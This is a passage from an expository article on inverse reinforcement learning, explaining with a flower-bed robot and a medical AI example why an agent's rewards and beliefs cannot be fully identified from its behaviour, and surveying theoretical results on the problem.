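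Brown and Young's results with new shapes were similarly surprising. According to their fitted model, training on a solid diamond makes an agent value solid circles more but has almost no effect on how it values hollow diamonds. Someone who described the goal as "diamonds" would have predicted the opposite.

Programs can help find situations worth testing. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) start an agent from many different positions and use an evolutionary algorithm to keep and vary the starting points that lead to the most unusual runs. The search favours runs that differ from earlier ones in where the agent goes, how much ground it covers and how certain it is of its actions. Such a search might find a garden corner where the flower-bed robot hesitates. But it changes only the starting position, so it would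 not move the flowers away from the wall. A person comparing two explanations would still have to build a garden where those explanations predict different routes.

Finally, researchers should repeat the test on agents trained from different random seeds. The seed sets the network's starting parameters and, in these mazes, the levels the agent trains on. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the choice was between the gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and others the line. In a further experiment, only one of 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a study of ten agents would probably have missed it.

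Because of this variation, an odd preference in any one of Brown and Young's agents could be due to its seed, since they had only one agent for each training history. Their conclusions are safest where they average over many agents. The flower-bed designers, however, want to explain one particular robot. If they retrain it from twenty seeds and all twenty robots avoid the bed, something in the training probably produces the detour. If only one does, the cause may be chance. Either way, they have to test the original robot in the altered gardens, since another robot that makes the same detour may be doing it for a different reason.

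## Why does the same behaviour fit more than one reward?

Testing in a garden without a wall can distinguish a robot that avoids flowers from one that follows walls. Some other pairs of reward functions lead to the same choices in every garden, so no such test can distinguish them. Theorists have worked out which pairs these are, and the designers can use the results to find out in advance which questions they can't answer with more runs. The proofs assume that the observer knows the probability of every action in every state, so more trajectories would not resolve any ambiguity that remains.

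### Rewards that every policy maximises

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for this case. The policy π is optimal if, in every state s, its action leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action a would reach:

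Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the policy's return from s′ onwards. V is a weighted sum of rewards, so each condition compares two weighted sums of the unknown rewards. If two reward functions satisfy all the conditions, so does their sum.

As with the weights earlier, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies the conditions for any policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such answers "silly". To avoid them, Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For the flower-bed robot, with the penalty for a step held at 1, the long route beats the short one by 2b − 6. This margin grows with b, so if the designers allow values up to 10, the rule returns 10. The rule picks one answer by convention and adds no evidence about the robot.

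The all-zero reward is easier to dismiss than a reward that predicts exactly the same behaviour but describes definite preferences quite different from the true ones.

### Moving reward along the route

Potential shaping produces rewards of this kind. It starts by giving every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential. The new reward for moving from s to s′ is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the robot really acts on b = 4, without discounting. Each step then has a reward of −1, or −5 if it lands on the bed, and reaching the door adds 10. Let Φ be 8 on bed cells and 0 elsewhere. The table covers the short route.

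| Step | Reward R | Change from Φ | New reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Path to path | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2. Path to bed | −5 | +8 | +3 |
| 3. Bed to bed | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 4. Bed to door | +9 | −8 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Stepping onto the bed now earns 3 points, but the short route still totals −2. The long route never touches the bed, so it still totals 0, and the robot still takes it.

The same thing happens for any potential. Along a route, each state's potential is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it moves on. With a discount, the factor γ on the added term makes the two cancel exactly. Only the starting state's potential remains, so shaping changes the return of every route from the same start by −Φ(start). In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero for this to hold. Subtracting the same number from every route's return doesn't change which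 route is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the environment's dynamics.

Someone who read R′ as a list of the robot's likes and dislikes would conclude that it enjoys stepping into flower beds, but under R it dislikes every bed cell. Its behaviour supports only the conclusion the two rewards share, that crossing the bed totals 2 points less than going round. Shaping can change the reward at a particular moment without changing how complete routes compare, so the robot's behaviour can't show how much it likes that moment.

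### What noisy choices reveal

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly how much the reward can vary without changing the behaviour under the field's standard behavioural models. Two of these models allow for mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)). Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting perfectly, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping its choices random. This is the form of the maximum-entropy model suited to environments with chance events.

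Under either model, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Skalse and Abate write that the policy determines R up to

PS_γ ⊙ S′R_τ.

PS_γ is the set of shaping changes for the discount γ. S′R_τ is the set of redistributions for the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state. The symbol ⊙ means the changes can be combined in any order.

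A redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same:

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)], with s′ drawn from τ(s, a).

Suppose the path beside the bed is slippery, and the robot slides onto the flowers in one step out of five. With b = 4, a slide has a reward of −5 and a safe step −1, so the average is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8. A reward of −1 for a slide and −2 for a safe step has the same average. Robots with these two rewards behave identically on this path, although the first reward penalises slides more and the second penalises safe steps more. Rewards for events that never happen can take any value.

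The result is easiest to understand for the Boltzmann model. Shaping lowers Q\*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the gaps between the actions' values stay the same, and so do their probabilities. Conversely, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is β times the gap between their values, so an observer who knows β can calculate every gap. The observer lacks only one number per state, the potential Φ(s).

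The policy leaves much of the reward function undetermined. In a garden with 50 cells and 4 possible moves, a reward function that can depend on the cell, the move and the next cell has 50 × 4 × 50 = 10,000 entries. The policy provides only three independent gaps per cell, or 150 numbers.

For many purposes the missing numbers don't matter. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Every reward that fits a noisy agent's behaviour therefore gives the same ranking in the environment where the observer watched the agent. If the designers retrained a robot on any of these rewards in the same garden, the best route would be the same.

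### Perfect agents reveal less

An agent that never makes a mistake gives the observer less to work with. Its choices show which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the observer can choose any number ψ(s) as the value of each state, and the reward R₂ fits as long as

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the best actions and only for those. The other actions can fall short by any amount.

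Suppose the robot always takes the 10-step detour. Its behaviour fits b = 4 and b = 400 equally well, but the two values rank the short route and a 30-step detour in opposite orders. The 30-step detour totals −20 under both values, while the short route totals −2 with b = 4 and −794 with b = 400. Skalse and Abate show that even perfect behaviour generally doesn't determine the full ranking of policies. The only exceptions are environments with one state and two actions.

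Even this assumes that when several actions tie for best, the agent uses all of them. If it always breaks ties the same way, the observer can't tell whether the other actions are worse or equally good, so the inferred reward may have the wrong set of optimal policies.

A trained network usually outputs a probability for every action, so the designers can read these probabilities as well as watch the robot's moves. Whether the probabilities show how much better one action is than another depends on the training. Some algorithms include a bonus for randomness, and at their optimum the probabilities follow the maximum-causal-entropy formula. Without the bonus, training tends to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so a move with a probability of 0.001 may be only slightly worse than the one the robot takes.

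### When the environment changes slightly

The guarantee about ranking policies holds only if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. To find out what happens when either changes, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose under one reward by optimising the other.

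They prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, the rewards that fitted the old behaviour include pairs at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The result holds for all three standard behavioural models and every policy an observer might see.

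Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of new dynamics with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves. Another could give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. The two are equivalent on the slippery grid, but on a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it.

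That is a large change in the dynamics, but a tiny one is enough if the rewards are large. On the path beside the flower bed, the robot has a 20 per cent chance of sliding at each step. Adding 4,000 to the reward for sliding and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for a safe step therefore leaves the average reward per step at −1.8, because the two changes cancel out. If the path dries slightly and the chance of sliding falls to 19 per cent, the average falls to about −52, and a robot that planned with these rewards would go far out of its way to avoid the path. If the signs of the two changes were reversed, the average would be about +48, and the robot would pace up and down the path.

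Changing the discount has the same effect on shaping, because the reward added on entering a state no longer cancels the reward subtracted on leaving it. The table shows the effect on R and R′, the two rewards for crossing the bed.

| Discount factor | Long route | Short route under R | Short route under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −2.64 | −2.99 | −1.62 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that plans with R still goes round the flower bed, while one that plans with R′ crosses it. If the bed's potential were 100 instead of 8, lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.99 would be enough to make the two robots take different routes.

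These are worst cases, but the robot's behaviour on the old path doesn't rule out that it values a slide at almost 4,000 points. Few designers would seriously suspect this, because they already have an opinion, formed independently of the trajectories, about which rewards are plausible. That opinion may well be right.

### Using the wrong behavioural model

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. In practice, the observer's model of this will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model tolerates. In the table, an error is tolerable if the inferred reward still has the property at the top of the column.

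| Observer's model | Ranks all policies correctly | Has the right optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Only if the error is in the noise level | If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only if the error is in the noise level | No simple description |
| Perfectly optimal | Generally not, even if the model is right | Only if the model is right |

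The noisy-choice models can still be used with the wrong noise level because the error only rescales the rewards. If the designers assume a β half the true size, they will infer values twice as large. From the robot's choices in the two gardens, they would infer weights of 2.2 for a step and 8.8 for a bed cell instead of 1.1 and 4.4, so b would still be 4. This holds only if the fit can adjust every weight. When the designers had a single garden, they fixed the weight of a step by assumption, so the fit could not adjust it.

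An observer who only needs the right optimal policies can use the Boltzmann model even if the agent's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action is always the most frequent one. A robot that can't make the tight turn breaks this condition, because its most frequent action at the start is the left turn, whatever it would have preferred.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can change the conclusion. Suppose the robot uses the designers' own weights, with b = 1, but discounts each later step by a factor of 0.3. The long route then has a slightly higher return, as in the first calculation for this garden. Designers who assume that the robot doesn't discount will see the detour and infer that b is at least 3. They will attribute the detour to a concern for flowers, when the robot took it because it discounts later steps.

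An error of this size would mislead almost any method, but Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can lead to an inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal. They add that reinforcement learning researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced a given policy.

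Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful, and anyone who estimates a policy from a finite number of runs will make some. The problem is clearest when an agent's rewards are tiny. The agent then acts almost at random, as would an agent with the opposite rewards, so a few chance choices could make the inferred rewards the opposite of the true ones. Considering only rewards above a minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without strengthening the agent's preferences between actions.

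The proofs show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. This is more encouraging than the theorems, but it helps only an observer who can improve the model.

### A robot that wants the opposite and always fails

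*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that we can't improve the model by learning both it and the reward from behaviour, unless we make further assumptions. The paper is about inferring what people want, but most of its argument applies to any agent.

1. Behaviour comes from a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes, so the observed policy π equals p(R).
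2. An observer who knows only the policy must consider every pair that produces it.
3. For any reward whatever, some planner produces π. For example, a planner could ignore its reward and always output π. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward.
4. The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.
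5. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward as if its sign were reversed: (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = π as well.
6. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program. The pair (−p, −R) is therefore about as simple as (p, R), and simplicity can't choose between them.

In the garden, the opposite robot is rewarded for steps and flowers and penalised for reaching the door, so the short route scores +2 and the long one 0. It is also perfectly anti-rational, which means it always picks the option with the lowest score, and so it takes the long route. Watching it in more gardens doesn't reveal that its reward is reversed, because its reversed way of choosing cancels this out in every garden.

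Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three "degenerate" pairs that are close to the simplest possible. The first has no preferences and a planner that always outputs π, so the robot in the garden would act out of pure habit. The second has a planner that looks only one move ahead and a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, so the robot turns left because it values turning left. The third reverses the sign of the second pair's reward and has a planner that minimises reward instead of maximising it. All three are this simple because each needs little more than a description of π, and any pair that produces π must contain at least that much information.

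Finally, they conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than these, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They support this with evidence about human irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include many such facts.

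The conjecture is less convincing for a trained robot, whose most natural description might be a few lines of reward and a standard planning algorithm. Even then, simplicity wouldn't single out that description. A short program for a reward and a planner is also a short program for the policy they produce, and the degenerate pairs can be built from that program with little extra code. The natural description is therefore at best about as simple as the degenerate pairs, and it is about as simple as its own opposite in any case.

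Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would leave the opposite pair, whose planner and reward are as complex as the originals. Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the intended answer is the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing the answer.

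The rival pairs make the same predictions, so someone who only wants to forecast the robot's moves can ignore the difference between them. The difference matters if the designers reuse the inferred reward. A competent new robot would go round the bed to the door if trained on R, but would trample the flowers for as long as the run lasted if trained on −R. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that any policy chosen without knowing the reward will, under some reward, lose at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

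People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. These "normative assumptions" cannot come from observing behaviour alone. The designers need similar assumptions about their robot, and have to work out which ones they can justify.

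### Watching the agent in several environments

Observing the agent in different environments reduces the ambiguity if the observer already has the right behavioural model. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer who can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions. They prove that a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. An observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments can do almost as well by repeatedly picking the most informative one.

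Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), study agents whose choices are partly random, as in the maximum-causal-entropy model. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper shows that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity when the reward depends only on the state and the action. Counting the unknowns suggests why. In the garden with 50 cells and 4 moves, such a reward has 200 entries. One environment leaves 50 unknown potentials. A second, with different dynamics or a different discount factor, adds 50 more, but both sets must give the same 200 rewards. That makes 200 equations for 100 unknowns, which is often enough to determine the reward up to a constant added to every entry.

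*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that this works in certain cases, but proves that it fails for any number of experts if the environment contains exogenous variables, which are features the agent can't influence. Suppose the robot gains 5 points whenever it rains. It collects the same bonus on every route, so removing the bonus wouldn't change its choices in any garden. The bonus would affect those choices only if the robot could control a sprinkler and counted the water as rain. The paper also describes when an incompletely identified reward is still good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment.

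These results have two limits. First, if the reward can also depend on where an action leads, changing the dynamics can't reveal shaping, so no rearrangement of the garden will distinguish R from R′. Second, the proofs require an agent that acts well, or at least noisily well, in each environment, and a trained network doesn't plan afresh when someone alters the simulator. If the path becomes less slippery but looks the same, the robot's action probabilities there won't change. The designers could retrain it on the drier path, but they would then be studying a new robot, which may have learned to pursue something else. Changes that the robot can see, such as an extended fence, are a better test, provided that it met enough variety in training to respond competently.

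### Restricting the possible rewards

Restricting the reward to a short list of considerations removes most of the ambiguity. If the reward must be a weighted sum of steps, bed cells and arrivals at the door, R′ no longer qualifies, because it rewards the first bed cell on the short route and penalises the second. That leaves three weights to infer instead of 10,000 entries. Shaping is still possible if every cell except the door has the same potential. This changes only the reward for reaching the door, which also explains why the door's weight stays unknown when every run ends there.

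Skalse and Abate examine such restrictions more generally. If the reward can't depend on the next state, redistribution alone can't change it. If only a single transition carries a reward, shaping can't change it either. Some of their worst results then no longer apply, but they conclude that the overall picture stays mostly the same. A restriction also helps only if the true reward belongs to the restricted set. Leaving walls off the list, for example, gave the wrong b for the robot that liked them. A list of considerations also doesn't exclude the opposite robot, which uses the same list with every sign reversed.

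### Knowing how the agent was trained

A robot's designers know far more about it than psychologists know about a person, because the designers wrote the reward function, chose the discount factor and built the simulator. They can therefore avoid some of the errors that the standard models are most sensitive to, at least if the trained network behaves as though it used the same discount and dynamics.

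They also know that training strengthens actions that led to reward, so they can reasonably assume that the robot is trying to do something that training rewarded, or something that accompanied it, and is fairly good at it. A robot that hates the door and reliably defeats its own wishes would be a strange result of this training. But training can't have selected against that robot, because it takes the same actions as the ordinary robot and earns the same score. The assumption about how training shapes motives rules it out instead, and this is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

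The assumption is also too weak to identify the reward. Someone who knew every detail of the CoinRun agent's training algorithm still could not tell from its behaviour in the training levels whether it had learned to seek the coin or to run right.

The planner is hard to measure directly by training many agents on known rewards and recording the behaviour each reward produces. Shah, Gundotra and others tried a two-step method of this general kind in 2019, learning the behavioural model separately from the reward, and Skalse and Abate report that this attempt met significant practical difficulties. With trained agents there is also a problem in principle, because the experimenter knows which reward scored each agent but not which reward the agent pursues. The method has to assume that the two agree, and the designers began their investigation because in their robot they seem to differ.

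### Accepting a set of answers

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest a different approach, which they adapt from econometrics. Instead of adding assumptions until only one reward remains, they describe the whole set that fits and ask whether its members disagree about anything that matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the thing the observer wants to know. The data are sufficient if

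f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. The same data can then be enough for one purpose and too ambiguous for another.

The designers' first two observations placed b between 3 and 5. If the flower bed and the short route stay the same, every value in that range predicts that the robot will go round when the detour takes 10 steps or fewer and cross when it takes 14 or more, so the designers don't need to know b more precisely for those gardens. The set of rewards that fit the observations still depends on the list of considerations and the behavioural model, and it would contain every possible reward without any assumption about the planner. But it shows where the remaining candidates disagree, and so which experiment to do next. Here that is a 12-step detour, which would divide the range in half.

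## Can motives be told apart from beliefs?

A 12-step detour would narrow the range for b only if the robot knows what happens when it crosses the bed. Suppose it has kept the trained weights, with b = 1, but expects that soil on its wheels will stop it from getting through the door with probability p. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses 2 bed cells, so the robot values it at 10(1 − p) − 4 − 2 = 4 − 10p. The long route is worth 0, so the robot goes round whenever p is above 0.4. A robot that doesn't expect soil to stop it goes round when b is above 3.

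More generally, a robot takes a detour of L steps when 10p + 2b is greater than L − 4. The left side is 7 for a robot with b = 1 and p = 0.5, and 8 for a robot with b = 4 and no false belief. Both robots therefore take the detour when it is 10 steps long but cross the bed when it is 14, as the designers saw. Trying more detour lengths would only measure 10p + 2b more precisely.

### Changing the size of the prize

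The false belief affects the robot's choice only through the prize it expects to lose, so the designers can separate the two terms by changing the prize. Let D be the reward for reaching the door, and suppose the robot can see this reward, perhaps as a number on the door. The robot now takes the 10-step detour when pD + 2b is greater than 6.

| Robot | D = 6: short route, long route | D = 10: short route, long route |
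|---|---|---|
| b = 1, p = 0.5 | −3, −4: crosses | −1, 0: goes round |
| b = 4, p = 0 | −6, −4: goes round | −2, 0: goes round |

The first robot risks the bed when there is little to lose. (All the totals at D = 6 are negative, so the step penalty has to apply while the robot stands still too, or it would do best by never setting out.)

A robot could also have a little of both, say b = 2 and p = 0.3. The designers can measure the two separately by finding the detour length at which the robot switches routes, which is 4 + 2b + pD. For the first robot in the table, this length is 9 steps at D = 6 and 11 at D = 10. For the second, it is 12 at both. The increase in length per point of prize is p, and subtracting 4 + pD from the length and halving the result gives b.

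The test depends heavily on how the robot was trained. If every practice door was worth 10, nothing in training rewarded the network for using the number on the door, so it will probably take the same route whatever the number is. The designers would then mistake a false belief for a strong aversion to flowers. To check for this, they can offer the robot a close door with a small prize and a distant door with a large one, with no flower bed nearby, and see whether the prize sizes affect its choice.

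Varied prizes in training create a different problem, because they can correct the robot's false belief. A robot with p = 0.5 that meets a flower bed and a prize of 6 will cross the bed, get through the door and begin to learn that soil is harmless. The belief is likely to survive only if small prizes seldom appeared near flower beds, or if soil did jam the door in training and the designers have since fixed the simulator.

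The designers also have to guess what the robot expects to lose. If it expects each bed cell to delay it by 3 steps, it behaves like a flower-averse robot with b = 4 at every prize size. To tell the two apart, the designers should vary the step penalty, again provided that the robot can see it and learned to respond to it. With the penalty doubled, the robot that expects delays also expects 22 points of penalties on the short route and 20 on the long one, so it still goes round. The flower-averse robot expects 16 on the short route and 20 on the long one, so it crosses the bed.

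Retraining is a poor substitute for these tests. If the designers force the robot across the bed and reward it using the original formula, it will probably start taking the short route whether it had a false belief or an aversion, because training corrects both.

### Assuming one to infer the other

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that a policy can't determine the reward, the beliefs and the discount factor together, because there are far more unknowns than observations. A common solution is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. For the flower-bed robot, this assumption means that p is zero and b accounts for the whole detour.

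Researchers can infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour when they know the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. Using that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. They watch someone perform tasks with known rewards, assume that the person is more likely to take actions that look better to them, and search for the beliefs about the environment that make the observed actions most probable. One task is not enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain the person's different behaviour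 in each.

In a simulated grid world, the method recovered the false beliefs that the researchers had given an artificial user. They could then accurately infer the user's rewards on new tasks. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the grid, inferred the wrong rewards. The researchers also tried a variant of the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which estimates rewards and beliefs together. This variant did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

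Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program used the inferred beliefs to work out where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to match, the players landed successfully much more often.

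If the flower-bed designers applied this method with the training reward as the known reward, they would wrongly infer a false belief about soil even if the robot had b = 4 and understood the garden perfectly. With ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, they would make the opposite mistake about the other robot, inferring a different reward when it has a false belief.

Some methods infer motives and beliefs together. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) trains agents to act optimally under many different rewards and beliefs, then finds the one that best explains the recorded behaviour. It recovered the reward and beliefs of a simulated agent. This search can succeed because it considers only agents that plan well and differ in a limited set of parameters. The prize-size test similarly reduces the problem to p and b.

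### An agent that knows its training environment

Even if the robot understands its practice gardens perfectly, its beliefs may be ambiguous in new ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict in that case. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, in which each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. They also assume that it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under this model. Utility, written Y, lies between 0 and 1.

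They call an agent grounded if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows from each of its decisions in the training environment. Economists call this condition rational expectations. It excludes the robot that wrongly fears soil in a garden it trained in, so the theory does not distinguish that robot from one that is averse to flowers. The theory shows what remains uncertain once the observer has assumed that the agent has no such false belief.

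Suppose someone now changes the environment by setting a variable Z to the value z. The preference gap between decisions d and d\* is the difference in utility that the agent expects:

Δ = Ê[Y | do(z, d)] − Ê[Y | do(z, d\*)]

Ê is an average under the agent's own model, and do(z, d) means that someone sets Z to z and the agent chooses d. If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d. An observer doesn't know the agent's model, but can calculate the lowest value of Δ across all models that fit the data. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d\*.

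### Two treatments and a blood-pressure drug

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Z is a blood-pressure reading of 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the treatment works. The AI has the exact success rate of each treatment at each reading. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that fixes the reading at 1.

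The table shows two world models that agree about training but disagree about the new patients.

| Patient type | Reading in training | What works in training | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
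| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Under the first model, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Under the second, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, although the two behave identically in training.

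The limits on Δ come from the 40 per cent of patients whose reading was already 1. The drug changes nothing for them, so treatment 1 still works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The other 60 per cent have never had a reading of 1, so each treatment might work for all of them or for none. The success rate is therefore between 40 and 100 per cent for treatment 1, and between 20 and 80 per cent for treatment 0.

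In the worst case for treatment 1, Δ is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still help a little, since without them both worst-case values would be −1.

### When an observer can rule something out

If the agent has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out d\* exactly when

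P(z, Y = 1 | d) > P(z, Y = 1 | d\*) + 1 − P(z | d\*),

where the probabilities come from training. The left side is the lowest possible success rate of d after the change, and the right side is the highest possible rate of d\*. Bellot and colleagues give a longer version for agents that see more about each case.

In the medical example, the treatment doesn't affect the reading. Let q be the share of training patients with a reading of 1, and let s and s\* be the success rates of the two treatments among them. The condition then becomes q > 1/(1 + s − s\*). With rates of 100 and 50 per cent, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of training patients had a reading of 1. If half or fewer did, no difference in success rates would be large enough to meet the condition.

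This is discouraging for tests in unfamiliar situations, because the possible values of Δ spread towards the full range from −1 to 1 as z becomes rarer in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so this theory would have given no prediction about where the agent would go when the researchers moved the coin.

Training in several environments can narrow the range. Suppose the flower-bed designers want to predict the robot's route in gardens with no wall and dry soil, which make up only 10 per cent of ordinary practice gardens. They also trained the robot in a second set of gardens with the wall removed, 80 per cent of which had dry soil. Using the second set, they can rule out a route if its average utility there was more than 0.25 below the other's. They could never rule one out using the ordinary gardens alone. Under the theorem, the observer can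 calculate the limits separately for each set and use the tightest, provided that the agent is grounded in all of them.

An unspecified change has the opposite effect. If the AI learns only that something has changed how patients' blood pressure arises, Δ can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the training data. The AI might believe that each patient now has the blood pressure at which treatment 1 fails, or the one at which it works, and the observer doesn't know which.

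Telling the AI how common each reading is among the new patients helps somewhat. Bellot and colleagues consider an older population in which 90 per cent have a reading of 1. For those patients, the limits are −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0, so both treatments remain possible.

### Unfairness and harm as the agent sees them

A causal model also covers what would have happened had things been different, so Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if an agent regards its own decisions as unfair or harmful. Under the definition they use, a decision is fair to someone if that person would have done equally well as a member of another group. The fairness gap is the utility that the agent thinks members of one group would have had in the other, minus the utility they actually have.

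Suppose a decision works for 70 per cent of a group. The agent might think that it would have worked for all of them, or none of them, had they belonged to the other group, so the gap between the two success rates can be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the percentage, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. Behaviour can therefore never show that the agent sees its decision as unfair, or as nearly fair.

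Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which compares outcomes when group membership changes and everything else about the case stays the same. Behaviour does narrow the range for this measure, but the limits they derive always include zero, because the two groups' shares of the cases can't add up to more than 1.

Harm is easier to bound. They count a decision as harming a patient if the patient would have done better under a default decision. Perceived harm is then the probability, in the agent's model, that the default would have worked and the chosen decision fails. If the default works at a rate r₀ and the chosen decision at a rate r, this probability lies between max(0, r₀ − r) and min(r₀, 1 − r). (The formula printed in the paper instead gives the limits on the probability that both decisions work, which doesn't match its definition of harm.)

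Across all training patients, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. If treatment 1 is the default and a grounded AI gives everyone treatment 0, it must expect to harm between 20 and 60 per cent of them. Harm differs from unfairness here because experimenters can give either treatment to similar patients and compare success rates, but they can't reassign patients to another group.

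### If the agent pursues something else

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues relax this assumption by supposing that the medical AI optimises its own definition of recovery, Y\*, which the observer can't measure. If nothing connects Y\* to the measured outcome Y, the observer can't infer anything from the data about the AI's choices in a new setting. They therefore assume that whenever Y is 1, Y\* is also 1 with a probability of at least α. When α is 0.9, the limits on Δ fall from −0.4 to −0.64 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.82 for treatment 0.

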